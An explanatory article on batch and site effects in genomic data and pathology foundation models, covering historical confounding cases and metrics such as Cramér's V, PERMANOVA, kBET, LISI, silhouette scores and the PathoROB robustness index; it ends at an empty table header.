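# Lessons from genomic batch effects for finding spurious site and device signals in models

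## What batch effects are, and how a trained model comes to use them

A batch effect is a systematic difference between groups of measurements that comes from how, where or when they were made, not from what was being measured. In one bladder cancer study, researchers measured the activity of thousands of genes in tumours with and without carcinoma in situ (an early, flat form of cancer) in the surrounding tissue. But the presence of carcinoma in situ was correlated with the date the laboratory processed the sample. Statisticians later examined only the study's normal samples, which had no tumours to make them differ. These samples also fell into groups, and the groups matched the processing dates perfectly.

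Much the same thing happens in medical imaging. In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) passed microscope images of tissue through nine neural networks built for pathology. Using only the networks' output, a simple classifier could identify which of two Dutch hospitals had supplied an image almost without error, although nobody had trained the networks to recognise hospitals. If one hospital had supplied most of the cancer images, a diagnostic tool built on such a network could score well by recognising the hospital, and it would then fail at other hospitals.

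### Where the measurements come from

A microarray is a small chip carrying thousands of spots of DNA, each matching one gene. Cells copy their active genes into RNA. A technician extracts this RNA from a sample, labels it (or a DNA copy of it) with a fluorescent dye, and washes it over the chip. The labeled material sticks to the spots it matches, and a scanner measures the brightness of each spot, producing a list of several thousand numbers for the sample. Sequencing machines instead read the letters of millions of short fragments, and software matches each fragment to a known genome and counts the matches by gene or by organism.

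Both technologies are sensitive to conditions nobody meant to measure, such as reagent lot, room temperature and ozone in the air. A change in one of these can shift the measured values of hundreds of genes at once. Normalisation, the routine step that gives all samples the same overall distribution of values, does not remove these shifts because they affect some genes and not others.

To make a tissue slide, a laboratory preserves the tissue chemically ("fixation"), cuts a thin slice, stains it to show cell structures in different colours, and mounts it on glass. A scanner then turns the slide into a very large digital image. *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology* treats this digitisation as the starting point of computational pathology. Each step affects how the image looks, and *Sources of Batch Effects in Histopathology* lists the causes as fixation and staining protocols, scanner type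 and resolution, later image processing, and accidents such as folded tissue or a misplaced coverslip. A whole slide is too large for most networks, so software cuts it into patches. Kömen and colleagues used patches 256 pixels wide, which cover about an eighth of a millimetre of tissue.

### The vocabulary

A trained network represents each input as a list of numbers, its embedding. A foundation model is a large network pretrained on broad data so that other people can reuse its embeddings for many tasks. To test whether a property can be read from the embeddings, researchers leave the network unchanged and train a simple classifier, called a probe, on its output. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, cautions that probes measure how well an attribute can be predicted but do not show why. The network may have learned the attribute in training, or the attribute may already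 be easy to predict from the input itself.

"Site" covers hospitals, laboratories, scanners and other devices, though *Site effects how-to and when* points out that in brain imaging it often means just the scanner. The site signal is the trace a site leaves in the data or in a model's representation of the data, and it can be very coarse. Rahbar shrank brain scans from six sites to 12 × 12 × 12 points and could still predict the site without a neural network, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

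The label is what a model learns to predict, such as a diagnosis. In genomics, it is the study group under comparison. Confounding means that site and label are correlated in the data, so either could explain a difference. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that will not hold where the model is used. For example, if one hospital supplied the cancer samples, its staining colour is a shortcut for predicting cancer.

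Sites differ in whom they measure as well as in their equipment. If one scanner serves mostly young people and another mostly old people, their images will differ even if the two machines are identical. *When no answer is better than a wrong answer* (Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues, 2025) quotes a consensus definition of batch effects as technical differences unrelated to any biological variation. Because sites also differ in their populations, the paper instead defines the batch effect causally, as the difference that the choice of batch itself makes to a measurement, with the person held fixed. Most data sets contain each person at one site only, so this difference has to be estimated by comparing similar people across sites. Where the sites have no similar people, it cannot be estimated from the data. The causal definition seems worth adopting here, though much of the literature uses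 "site effect" for the combined effect of machine and patients.

### A model of one measurement

Statisticians usually write a measurement as a sum:

measurement = baseline + label effect + site effect + (site scale × noise)

The model comes from work on microarrays and is the basis of ComBat, the best-known genomic correction method. It applies to one feature at a time, and each feature has its own values for every term.

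| Term | For one gene | For one coordinate of an embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The gene's usual level of activity | The coordinate's usual value over all images |
| Label effect | How far disease raises or lowers that activity | How far diseased tissue moves the coordinate |
| Site effect | A constant shift, for example from a brighter dye lot | A constant shift, for example from a darker stain |
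| Noise | Variation between people, and random error | Variation between patients and between patches |
| Site scale | How much one laboratory stretches or shrinks that variation | How much one scanner stretches or shrinks it |

Versions used in practice add terms for age, sex and other known characteristics. They also need a convention to separate the baseline from the site effects, because raising the baseline and lowering every site effect by the same amount gives the same fitted values. *Empirical assessment of the assumptions of ComBat with diffusion tensor imaging* gives the usual convention, that the site effects add up to zero when weighted by the number of samples from each site.

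The shift and the scale have a fairly direct physical meaning for genes, but for embeddings they are more of a convenience. A network applies many nonlinear transformations to its input, so a darker stain may not simply add a constant to each coordinate of the embedding. The shift-and-scale model also has no term for how features vary together, which can differ between sites as well.

Even so, the sum makes clear what confounding does. Take two sites, A and B, and compare the average of one feature in patients and in healthy controls. The difference comes to

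label effect + (share of patients from A − share of controls from A) × (site effect of A − site effect of B)

Suppose the disease raises a feature by 0.5, site A's measurements read 2 units higher than site B's, and A supplied 80% of the patients and 20% of the controls. The observed difference between patients and controls is 0.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.7, of which 1.2 comes from the site. If A had supplied the same share of patients as of controls, the site would add nothing to the difference, however large the site effect. If A had supplied 20% of the patients and 80% of the controls, the difference would be −0.7, and the disease would appear to lower the feature. If A had supplied all the patients and B all the controls, the difference would be 2.5, which a disease effect of 0.5 and a site effect of 2 would explain as well as a disease effect of 2 and a site effect of 0.5, and more samples from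 the same design would not show which was right.

### When a site signal does harm

A trained model may or may not use the features that carry the site signal. The signal causes harm if it is present in the input, it is associated with the label in the training data, the model uses it, and the association is different where the model is deployed.

Kömen and colleagues varied how strongly tumour was associated with hospital while holding nearly everything else fixed. They trained probes to tell tumour from normal tissue in lymph-node patches from the two Dutch hospitals. Each of the four training sets had 30,000 patches, half of them tumour and half from each hospital. Tumour made up half of each hospital's patches in the first set, two thirds of one hospital's and one third of the other's in the second, and five sixths and one sixth in the third. In the fourth, one hospital supplied all the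 tumour patches and the other all the normal ones. In the test patches, the association between tumour and hospital was always reversed.

After balanced training the probes were more than 90% accurate. Accuracy dropped markedly with the third set and fell below chance (50%) with the fourth, as expected from the reversed shares in the arithmetic above. The networks were the same in every run, so the hospital was always equally easy to read from the embeddings, but using it did not help a probe fit the balanced training set.

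The fourth set is harsher than most real data. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (Pritha, Wang and Hu, 2026) examines a more ordinary case, a collection of 460 liver MRI examinations from three scanners. Cirrhosis, the most advanced stage of scarring, accounted for 38% of the examinations on one scanner, 61% on the second and 52% on the third. Guessing the more common outcome for each scanner, without looking at the liver, would be right about 60% of the time, against 52% for always guessing cirrhosis. The gain is modest, but a model will learn to exploit it if the scanner is easy to detect from the images. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (Tao, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tests the extreme case, with all the patients with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder taken from one site and all the controls from another. The accuracy of "diagnosis" from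 brain scans reached 100%, compared with 72% and 77% for the same embeddings within single sites.

Many alarming results show that a hospital can be identified from a model's representations, but this is weak evidence that the model uses that information. Pritha and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model can encode an attribute without relying on it, and in their own data the strength of the scanner signal did not predict how well a representation performed on a new scanner. Kömen and colleagues similarly found that newer networks generally carried stronger hospital signals than older ones, yet the probes built on them held up slightly better under the two intermediate training sets.

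The change at deployment matters just as much, because a model that recognises a hospital keeps gaining accuracy from it as long as that hospital keeps seeing sicker patients. Such a model is still a problem, since two patients with identical disease would get different scores depending on where their tissue was stained. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) raise this concern in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. A model that learned only real pathology, with no shortcut, can also fail if a new scanner produces images unlike anything in the training data. Balancing site against label in training does not help with that problem.

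### Testing features and predicting labels

Genomic studies mostly test which of several thousand features differ between groups whose labels the analyst already has. The analyst can therefore include both site and label in one equation and estimate the effect of each. A machine learning model has to accurately predict the labels of new cases, often from a site that contributed no training data, so a correction that needs the label can't be applied to those cases.

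The two aims also differ in how much evidence they need from any single feature. Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, compared them on data from 102 men, 50 healthy and 52 with prostate cancer, with 6,033 gene measurements each. Efron trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on a random half of the men, and it made one error on the other 51. Efron then deleted all 348 genes that the forest had used and trained a new one, which used 364 other genes and made no errors. After those genes were deleted too, a third forest made one error.

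Evidently many genes each carried a little information, and almost any collection of them would be enough for prediction. In Efron's theoretical analysis, if *N* genes carry no information, accurate prediction becomes possible with on the order of the square root of *N* informative genes, but identifying the informative genes requires on the order of *N* of them. With 10,000 uninformative genes, that means very roughly hundreds of informative genes for prediction and thousands for identification.

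The same arithmetic holds for traces of a scanner. Suppose a scanner shifts each of 1,000 independent coordinates by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 50 images per scanner, the expected difference in any one coordinate is half a standard error, too small to notice. Added together with the right signs, the 1,000 shifts separate the two scanners by about 3.2 standard deviations, enough to identify the scanner correctly 94% of the time. This is a rough upper estimate, because real coordinates are not independent and a model has to learn the signs from data. Still, a model may be able to identify the site even if an auditor who tests features one by one finds nothing.

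Efron's prostate data may contain an example of this. Efron trained on the men with the lowest identification numbers and tested on those with the highest, keeping the same mix of patients and controls. The forest's error rose from 2% with a random split to 24%, and the error of a second method, boosting, rose from 4% to 28%. Efron suspected that the study had enrolled the men in numerical order and that its methods had changed slightly over time, but could not confirm it.

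Efron made the cause clear by simulating a trial of 400 people, one per day, alternating between treatment and control, with 200 genes. No gene had a lasting connection with the treatment, but now and then a gene became "active" for 30 days, running high in one randomly chosen group and low in the other. A random forest tested on randomly chosen days was wrong only 19% of the time, because nearly every test day had training days on either side of it. When it was trained on the first 320 days and tested on the last 80, it was wrong about 45% of the time. A randomly chosen test set shares its dates, machines and hospitals with the training set, so a shortcut that depends on them raises the test score along with the training score.

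## Working out which samples came from which site or device

An audit starts with a table that lists each sample's origin and label. Often nobody has made one. The published description of a data set may list the hospitals or laboratories but leave out the machines and dates, which the auditor then has to recover from the data files.

### Reading the origin from sequence files

In 2014 Lin and colleagues, members of the Mouse ENCODE Consortium, compared gene activity in 13 tissues from humans and mice. They found that a human organ generally looked more like other human organs than like the same organ in a mouse. Most earlier studies had found the opposite, and the result raised doubts about how well mice can stand in for people in medical research.

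Gilad and Mizrahi-Man (2015), in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, asked the original team which sequence files it had used, and worked out from them how the laboratory had run the samples. In these files a header line precedes each fragment of sequence. One from the mouse pancreas sample reads:

`@D4LHBFN1:276:C2HKJACXX:4:1101:3448:12374 1:N:0:AGTTCC`

The first four fields are the machine (D4LHBFN1), the run (276), the flowcell (C2HKJACXX) and the flowcell lane (4). The flowcell is the glass slide on which the machine reads the fragments. The remaining fields are mostly the fragment's position on the slide and the short barcode that marks the sample. Older versions of the software recorded the machine and lane but not the run or flowcell, so the same analysis of older files would have traced samples less precisely.

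The 26 samples turned out to come from five batches, each a single lane on one of four machines:

| Batches | Human samples | Mouse samples |
|---|---|---|
| Two lanes of the same run | 11 | 0 |
| Two runs on different machines | 0 | 11 |
| One mixed lane | 2 | 2 |

Each human-only batch had a mouse-only counterpart with nearly the same tissues, so the design balanced tissues well across batches but hardly balanced species.

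### The dispute over adjusting the mouse data

Gilad and Mizrahi-Man first reproduced the grouping by species. They then adjusted the data with ComBat, supplying the batch, species and tissue of every sample, and the samples grouped mainly by tissue. They also changed several other steps of the analysis, but only the batch adjustment made a large difference.

Some of the species difference remained after the adjustment. Principal component analysis finds the main patterns of variation in a data set and ranks them by how much of it they account for. In the adjusted data, none of the first five components, which together accounted for 56% of the variation, separated the species, but the sixth, which accounted for 6%, did. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man acknowledged that removing the batch effect had also removed most of the species effect, and they called the original conclusions "unwarranted, not wrong".

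Lin and colleagues replied that the reanalysis was flawed because most lanes held one species each, so adjusting for lane amounted to adjusting each species separately. The consortium had already shown that this makes samples group by tissue. Lin and colleagues also pointed to the four samples in the mixed lane, which the laboratory had prepared later than the other 22. If batch effects dominated, those four should have resembled each other, but they did not.

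The paper's reviewers accepted its point about the design but had doubts about the adjustment. Michael Eisen saw the adjusted plots more as illustrations of the problem than as results, because correcting for batch was bound to remove the species signal. Irizarry (2015), in *Is it species or is it batch?*, made a similar objection and, as a reviewer, suggested a more modest check, which was to compare the two machines using only mouse samples and the two lanes using only human samples. Differences between samples of the same species can't be due to species, so they give a lower bound on how large the technical effects might be. Gilad agreed that a correction was futile with this design, but thought it was the consortium's job to rule out a technical explanation.

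The consortium then sequenced 24 of the 26 samples again, with the species mixed within lanes, and still found grouping by species. Gilad analyzed the new data and found that matching human and mouse tissues were closer together than before. The correlation between their positions on the first principal component rose from 0.40 to 0.64, but I think that rise is weak evidence because there were only about a dozen pairs of tissues.

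The new sequencing makes it much less likely that lanes and machines explain the original result, but it can't remove differences that arose before sequencing. The human tissue came from deceased donors and the mouse tissue from ten-week-old littermates, so age, handling and the decay of RNA after death all differed along with species. An audit needs a separate table for each stage where samples could have diverged, from collection through preparation to the final machine.

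### Where to look in images and sound

Image and sound files often contain information about the device that made them, but converting the files can remove it. DICOM, the standard format for medical scans, has a header that describes the machine and the examination. Digital cameras store similar details in photographs as EXIF data.

| Data | Where to look | What often goes missing |
|---|---|---|
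| CT, MRI and X-ray | DICOM header: institution, manufacturer, model, serial number, software version, date | Export to PNG or JPEG drops the header. Conversion to NIfTI, a common format in brain imaging, keeps the geometry but little about the machine. Anonymisation may delete the institution and shift the dates. |
| Tissue slides | Barcode on the slide's label; scanner model, magnification and scan date in the slide file | Cutting the slide into patches drops the file's header. Data providers often delete the picture of the label to protect patients. |
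| Photographs, for example of skin | EXIF data: camera make, model, settings, date | Many websites, messaging apps and editing programs strip EXIF data. |
| Sound recordings | File format, sampling rate, encoder tags, sometimes the recorder's name | Converting every file to one format overwrites most of these. |

Sample names can also identify the site. In The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of tumour data, each sample's identifier includes a code for the institution that supplied the tissue.

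The site signal stays in the data even when the header is lost. Image dimensions, compression marks and file numbering can still point to a source, and a recording that was once compressed as an MP3 usually lacks the highest frequencies even after conversion to another format. After conversion, a model can therefore still recognise the site when the auditor no longer knows which one it was. It's best to extract the headers before converting anything and keep them in a separate file.

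A file's date is of little use in the table if it is only the day somebody copied the file. Samples with no recorded origin should have their own category, because most of them may come from one hospital.

### Measuring the association with Cramér's V

Suppose a data set has two hospitals with 600 patients each:

| | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 500 | 100 |
| Hospital B | 100 | 500 |

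Cramér's V summarises how closely two such categories go together, from 0 for independence to 1 when one determines the other. First work out the count that each cell would have if site and label were independent, which is its row total times its column total, divided by the number of samples *N*. Then add up the squared deviations from those counts:

χ² = sum over cells of (observed − expected)² / expected

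V = √( χ² / (*N* × (*k* − 1)) )

Here *k* is the smaller of the number of rows and the number of columns. In the example, every expected count is 600 × 600 / 1,200 = 300, and every observed count differs from it by 200. So χ² = 4 × 200² / 300 = 533.3, and V = √(533.3 / 1,200) = 0.67.

A rule that labels everyone from hospital A diseased and everyone from hospital B healthy is right for 1,000 of the 1,200 patients, or 83.3%, using only the hospital. If each hospital had 300 diseased and 300 healthy patients, V would be 0 and the same rule would be right for 50%. A model with 83% accuracy on the original data may therefore have learned nothing about the disease.

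With two equal hospitals and equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients, V equals the multiplier on the site effect in the sum given earlier. Hospital A supplied five sixths of the diseased patients and one sixth of the healthy ones, so V is two thirds, and two thirds of any difference between the hospitals appears in the comparison between diseased and healthy patients. The third training set of Kömen and colleagues had the same proportions, and accuracy fell markedly once the association was reversed. For species and batch in the mouse ENCODE data, V is 0.92.

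V can mislead in both directions. It is high by chance when there are many small sites. For example, with 200 patients spread over 40 hospitals, a V of about 0.44 is typical even if site and label are unrelated. Shuffling the labels many times and recalculating V each time gives a fair baseline.

V can also be misleadingly small when a disease is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients at one hospital have the disease, and 10 of 1,000 at another. V is only 0.12. Calling everyone healthy is right 97% of the time, and knowing the hospital does not improve that accuracy. But a model that used only the hospital, giving higher scores to patients from the first, would rank a random diseased patient above a random healthy one 67% of the time, counting ties as half. I would always read the table of counts along with V, and look especially for empty cells.

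### Two earlier cases

In 2007 Spielman and colleagues reported that 1,097 of 4,197 genes differed in activity between people of European and Asian descent. Their strict threshold misses many real differences, so Akey, Biswas and colleagues (2007), in *On the design and analysis of gene expression studies in human populations*, estimated the total from the full set of p-values instead. If no genes differed, the p-values would spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the excess of small ones indicates how many genes do differ. They estimated that at least 78% of the genes differed, which seemed implausible. The same team had recently estimated about 17% for people of European and African descent.

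Akey and colleagues downloaded the raw microarray files and read the date in each header. The laboratory had processed the European samples mainly in 2003 and 2004, and all the Asian samples in 2005 and 2006. When they compared the samples by year, ignoring population, they estimated that 94% of genes differed. After adjusting for year, they estimated that 0% differed between the populations.

The 0% does not show that the populations are alike, because adjusting for year removes nearly everything that distinguishes them in these data. A comparison among the European samples alone is more informative, because population could not cause differences there. An estimated 79% of genes in those samples differed by year, which established that the technical effect was real and widespread. Irizarry later proposed this kind of check for the mouse data. It remained unknown how much of the original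 difference the technical effect explained, and Akey and colleagues did not claim that it explained all of it.

Spielman and Cheung conceded in their reply that the randomisation described in their paper had not taken place. They defended the findings partly by citing a separate study, which they argued confirmed them. This was the right sort of evidence because their own data could not settle the question.

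The second case is closer to a modern diagnostic model because it involved a trained classifier. In 2002 Petricoin and colleagues reported that a pattern of proteins in blood could reveal ovarian cancer. A mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by mass, produced thousands of measurements per sample, and an algorithm searched them for a pattern that separated women with cancer from women without it. The team then tested the pattern on samples with masked diagnoses. Early results suggested nearly perfect accuracy, and a commercial test followed.

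*Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum* (Baggerly, Morris and Coombes, 2004) compared three of the group's experiments. Results from one experiment generally did not hold in the others, and the calibration of the mass measurements looked suspect in all three. A later letter, *High-resolution serum proteomic patterns for ovarian cancer detection (multiple letters)* (Baggerly, Edmonson and colleagues, 2004), added that diagnosis was associated with the date of the run.

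In the ovarian data, processing group and diagnosis split the samples in exactly the same way, so about 52% of the 15,154 measured features differed between processing groups and the same percentage differed between diagnoses. Masking the diagnoses does not prevent this confounding if the masked samples follow the same pattern of runs. A further analysis, *Signal in noise*, found the successful pattern biologically implausible and the published method no better than chance. The US Food and Drug Administration blocked use of the test pending further validation.

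### Why full confounding cannot be repaired

As V rises, the data contain less information for separating site from label. Suppose the label has two values, noise is similar everywhere, and an analyst fits an equation with one term for site and one for label. The estimated label effect is then as precise as it would be in a balanced study with *N* × (1 − V²) samples, a number that falls to zero when V reaches 1. For the 1,200 patients in the running example, it is about 667. For the 26 mouse ENCODE samples, it is four, the same as the number of samples in the mixed lane, where only one tissue came from both species.

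A fully confounded comparison gives only the sum of the label effect and the difference between sites, and any way of splitting that sum fits the data equally well. In genomic data, the site difference is typically much larger than the label effect, according to *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* (Oytam, Sobhanmanesh and colleagues, 2016).

If all the diseased patients come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from the other, no method that sees only the data can tell whether the disease or the scanners caused the difference between the hospitals' images. Either cause alone can produce the same data, so any such method must give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in at least one. The argument does not depend on the shifts being constant, and it applies to neural networks as well as to least squares and ComBat.

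Correction software may still return an answer. A correction that ignores the labels removes the disease signal along with the site effect, while one that protects the labels can leave in a site effect that looks like disease. This second problem creates false confidence and needs separate treatment. Testing the model on more patients from the same two hospitals does not help either.

The missing information has to come from outside the data set. The same people could have scans at both hospitals, or a third hospital could contribute both diseased and healthy patients. Even a few healthy patients from the first hospital would help, though the estimate would then depend almost entirely on them. An analyst can also assume that the machines make no difference, but this assumption needs separate evidence. Irizarry points out that the mouse ENCODE team had implicitly made this assumption.

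## Measuring how strongly site shows in data and in model representations

A table of origins shows how unevenly the sites contributed to each label, but the auditor has to find out separately how much their measurements differ. The same tools can measure this difference in gene activity, simple image statistics and a model's embeddings.

### Principal components

The quickest check, which takes a few minutes, is to compute the first five or ten principal components, plot the samples along them, and colour the points by site, by date and by label. The next step is to calculate R² for each component, which is the share of the variation along it that comes from differences between the sites' averages, and then to do the same for the label.

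In 2010 a group of statisticians ran this check on nine genomic data sets, with the processing date or processing group standing in for batch. They also tested every feature separately, and between 32.1% and 99.5% of features were associated with date or group. Six of the data sets had a study outcome to compare with batch:

| Data set | Features associated with date or group | Best R² of a top component with batch | Best R² with outcome |
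|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder cancer, gene activity | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| European and Asian populations, gene activity | 73.7% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Ovarian cancer, blood proteins | 51.7% | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Reference populations, DNA copy number | 99.5% | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Bipolar disorder, DNA copy number | 83.8% | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 1000 Genomes Project, DNA sequencing | 32.1% | 0.85 | 0.21 |

A top component tracked batch more closely than outcome in four of the six datasets. In the bladder data, a top component tracked outcome more closely. In the ovarian data, the association was equally strong for both because processing group and diagnosis were fully confounded.

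Kömen and colleagues took lung tumour patches from five sites and tried to predict the site using only the first few components of each network's embedding. For two of the four networks they examined this way, ten components predicted the site almost as well as the full embedding, and the other two networks needed 20 to 30. Many components carried some of the site signal, so deleting the one or two strongest would not have removed it.

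The method can miss a site signal that is consistent but small, because components are ordered by variance and few people look past the tenth. It also compares only averages, so it can't show changes in how genes vary together. In the population data, many pairs of genes that rose and fell together in one year moved in opposite directions in another. A high R² may be harmless if it reflects differences between the sites' patients.

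### Shares of variance

Adding up the components' R² values, each weighted by its component's share of the total variance, gives a single figure for the whole data set. Suppose the first component holds 40% of the variance and has an R² of 0.1 with site, the second holds 20% and has an R² of 0.8, and the rest have an R² of 0. Site then accounts for 4% + 16% = 20% of the variance. *Data normalization for addressing the challenges in the analysis of single-cell transcriptomic* describes a variant that counts only the components significantly associated with batch and scales the result by the variance in the first 50 components.

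The figure needs a baseline because, even if site has no effect, the expected share for *k* sites and *N* samples is (*k* − 1) / (*N* − 1). With 200 patients from 40 hospitals, that is about 20%, the same as in the example.

The shares of variance explained by site and label also overlap whenever the two are associated. Among the 1,200 patients from two hospitals, Cramér's V between hospital and disease was 0.67. If the disease explains 30% of the variance in a feature and the hospitals' machines are identical, the hospital will still appear to explain V² × 30%, or about 13%. Calculating the site's share separately for patients with and without the disease avoids this, as long as each group includes patients from both hospitals.

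### Permutation tests on distances

PERMANOVA (permutational multivariate analysis of variance), a test common in ecology, uses the distances between samples instead of their features. It therefore suits embeddings, which researchers usually compare by the angle between them (cosine distance), and microbe counts, which have their own distance measures.

Square the distance between every pair of samples, add up the squares and divide by the number of samples. This gives the total variation. Do the same within each site and add the results to get the variation within sites. The difference between the two totals is the variation between sites, and the test statistic is

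F = (between-site variation / (*k* − 1)) / (within-site variation / (*N* − *k*))

A permutation test then shuffles the site labels many times and recalculates F each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an F at least as large as the F from the original labels.

Suppose site A has two samples at positions 0 and 1 on a line, and site B has two at 4 and 5. The squared distances between all pairs add up to 68, and dividing by the four samples gives a total variation of 17. The variation within sites is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which leaves 16 between them. Site therefore accounts for 94% of the variation, and the F statistic is 32. But there are only three ways to divide four samples into two pairs, so a permutation test can't give a p-value below one in three. With 20,000 image patches, even a site share of a fraction of a percent will be highly significant. The share is therefore the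 number to report, with the p-value as a check on it.

Patches from one slide resemble each other at any hospital, so the permutation test has to shuffle whole patients between sites rather than single patches. Shuffling only among patients with the same disease label keeps a real disease difference from counting as a site effect. The test can also give a significant result when one site's samples are merely more varied than another's, especially if the sites differ in size.

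### Neighbourhood measures from single-cell genomics

Single-cell sequencing measures gene activity in each cell separately. Researchers often merge data on hundreds of thousands of cells from many laboratories, a step they call "integration". To see whether it worked, they check whether each cell's nearest neighbours come from a mixture of laboratories.

The *k*-nearest-neighbour batch-effect test, or kBET, compares the mix of batches around a cell with the mix in the whole data set, using the same χ² sum as Cramér's V. *A benchmark of batch-effect correction methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* applies it to a random 10% of cells and reports the fraction that fail, so 0 means good mixing and 1 means none. *Comparison of Scanpy-based algorithms to remove the batch effect from single-cell RNA-seq* warns that the result depends on the neighbourhood size. With two equal batches, a neighbourhood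 of 10 cells split 7 to 3 gives χ² = 1.6 and passes at the usual 5% level, but one of 50 cells split in the same proportions, 35 to 15, gives χ² = 8 and fails.

The local inverse Simpson's index (LISI) converts the mix of batches in a neighbourhood into an effective number of batches. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared batch shares. An even split between two batches gives 2, a 90:10 split gives 1.22, and a neighbourhood from one batch gives 1, which *BEENE* describes as the worst score. However, a low value can occur even with perfect mixing. If one hospital supplied 90% of all the samples and another supplied the rest, perfect mixing would also give 1.22.

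Both measures indicate poor mixing when batches contain different kinds of cells, even if the batches have no technical differences. *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics* therefore runs kBET separately for each cell type. The equivalent for a diagnostic data set is to run kBET separately for each diagnosis.

### The trouble with silhouette scores

The silhouette score compares distances between groups. For one sample, let *a* be the average distance to the others in its own group and *b* the average distance to the samples in the nearest other group. The score is

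s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score, s, is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. Statisticians designed it to help choose the number of clusters in unlabelled data. Single-cell researchers later used it to measure how well batches mix, treating each batch as a group and computing 1 − |s|. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, counted 66 papers in Nature Portfolio journals that used silhouettes to score batch-effect removal, and they argue that researchers should stop using the unadjusted versions.

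Their main objection concerns the words "nearest other group". Imagine four hospitals of equal size. A and B overlap completely, C and D overlap completely, and the two pairs lie far apart. For a sample from A, the average distance is 1 to other samples from A, 1 to those from B, and 10 to those from C or D. The nearest other group is B, so s = 0 and the mixing score is a perfect 1. Rautenstrauch and Ohler's repair averages over all the other groups, which makes *b* equal to 7 and the mixing score about 0.14. (Their version also uses cosine distance.)

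In real bone marrow data from several donors at several sites, where the sites differed more than the donors did, the standard silhouette score was better for embeddings with stronger batch effects. In an atlas of breast cells, it ranked three versions of the data in the reverse of the correct order. Silhouettes are also unreliable for checking that cell types stay distinct, because they reward compact, round clusters, which real cell types may not form.

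Pathology data can have the same nested structure. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) plotted one network's embeddings of lymph-node patches from five Dutch hospitals. Three of the hospitals used the same model of scanner, and their patches formed a single cloud. The other two each used a different scanner, and the patches from each formed a separate cloud. For patches from the first three hospitals, a standard silhouette score would indicate nearly perfect mixing.

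Rautenstrauch and Ohler got correct rankings by combining a version of LISI calculated within cell types with a separate measure of how well the cell types stay separate. The second measure is essential because a correction that turned all the data into noise would mix the batches perfectly. No single score is generally accepted. *A Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Batch Integration Metrics and sBEE* reports that benchmarks often rank the same methods differently depending on the measure, and proposes a new measure.

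### Predicting the site with a probe

A probe for site is usually the most sensitive of these tools. It must be trained on some patients and tested on others, with all of each patient's images on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the probe can succeed by recognising the individual slide.

How strong a site signal appears depends on the classifier used to measure it. Kömen and colleagues compared a linear probe with two distance-based classifiers before and after stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of every image to a common reference. Normalisation lowered the accuracy of the distance-based classifiers more than that of the linear probe. The linear probe still identified the hospital more than 97% of the time for most networks on the two Dutch hospitals, and more than 80% of the time on the five lung tumour sites. A correction can therefore look successful on kBET or LISI,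 which also rely on distance, yet leave a site signal that a linear model can still detect easily.

Accuracy at predicting site also needs a baseline. When sites differ in sample size, it's better to calculate accuracy for each site and average the results, so that always guessing the largest site scores no better than chance. A low score from a linear probe does not rule out a site signal that a more flexible model could detect.

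A site probe may score high because of differences between patients rather than machines, or even because of the label. Tao and colleagues obtained a perfect "diagnosis" from brain scans in which site and diagnosis were fully confounded, so their classifier was in effect a site probe. Nearly every large network scores close to 100% on the probe, so the score is a poor measure of how strong the site signal is relative to the biology.

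### PathoROB and its robustness index

PathoROB is a public benchmark that compares the two signals. Kömen, de Jong and ten co-authors published it in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind much of the work, it contains about 100,000 tissue patches from 34 medical centres and covers 28 biological classes, such as tumour types. The team balanced the data so that class and centre were not confounded, then tested 20 foundation models. Probes identified the hospital with 88–98% accuracy, depending on the model. Aignostics, a company that took part, now uses the benchmark to present its own model as robust.

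The robustness index looks at the *k* nearest neighbours of each patch, leaving out patches from the same slide. It counts only two kinds of neighbour: those with the same class but another hospital (SO), and those with another class but the same hospital (OS). With both counts added up over all patches,

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

A value of 1 means that every neighbour counted shares the sample's biological class but not its hospital, and 0 means that every one shares its hospital but not its class. Neighbours that share both or neither do not count, because their closeness does not show whether class or hospital had more influence.

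For example, a tumour patch from hospital A might have ten neighbours, of which five are tumour patches from A, two are tumour patches from B, and three are normal patches from A. The index for this neighbourhood is 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4, so slightly more neighbours share only the patch's hospital than share only its tissue type.

The 2025 version from de Jong and colleagues divided the number of neighbours with the same class by the number from the same hospital, here 7 / 8 = 0.875. This ratio has no upper limit, and a value above 1 meant that biology dominated. The five tumour patches from A appear in both counts, so the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when SO exceeds OS, which is also when the new index exceeds 0.5. Apart from that shared midpoint, one score cannot be calculated from the other. If the patch had 95 neighbours from its own class and hospital instead of five, the old ratio would rise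 to 97 / 98 = 0.99, while the new index would still be 0.4.

Published values also differ because the two versions used different images and neighbourhood sizes. In 2025, only Virchow2 passed the midpoint, at 1.2, and UNI2-h scored 0.93. On PathoROB, the same UNI2-h model scores 0.76, well above that scale's midpoint.

Filiot and colleagues give the index for each of three data sets: cancer types from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), lymph nodes with and without tumour (Camelyon), and oesophageal tissue. The last column shows the average after they fine-tuned each model to reduce the site signal.

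| Model | TCGA | Camelyon | Oesophagus | Average | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
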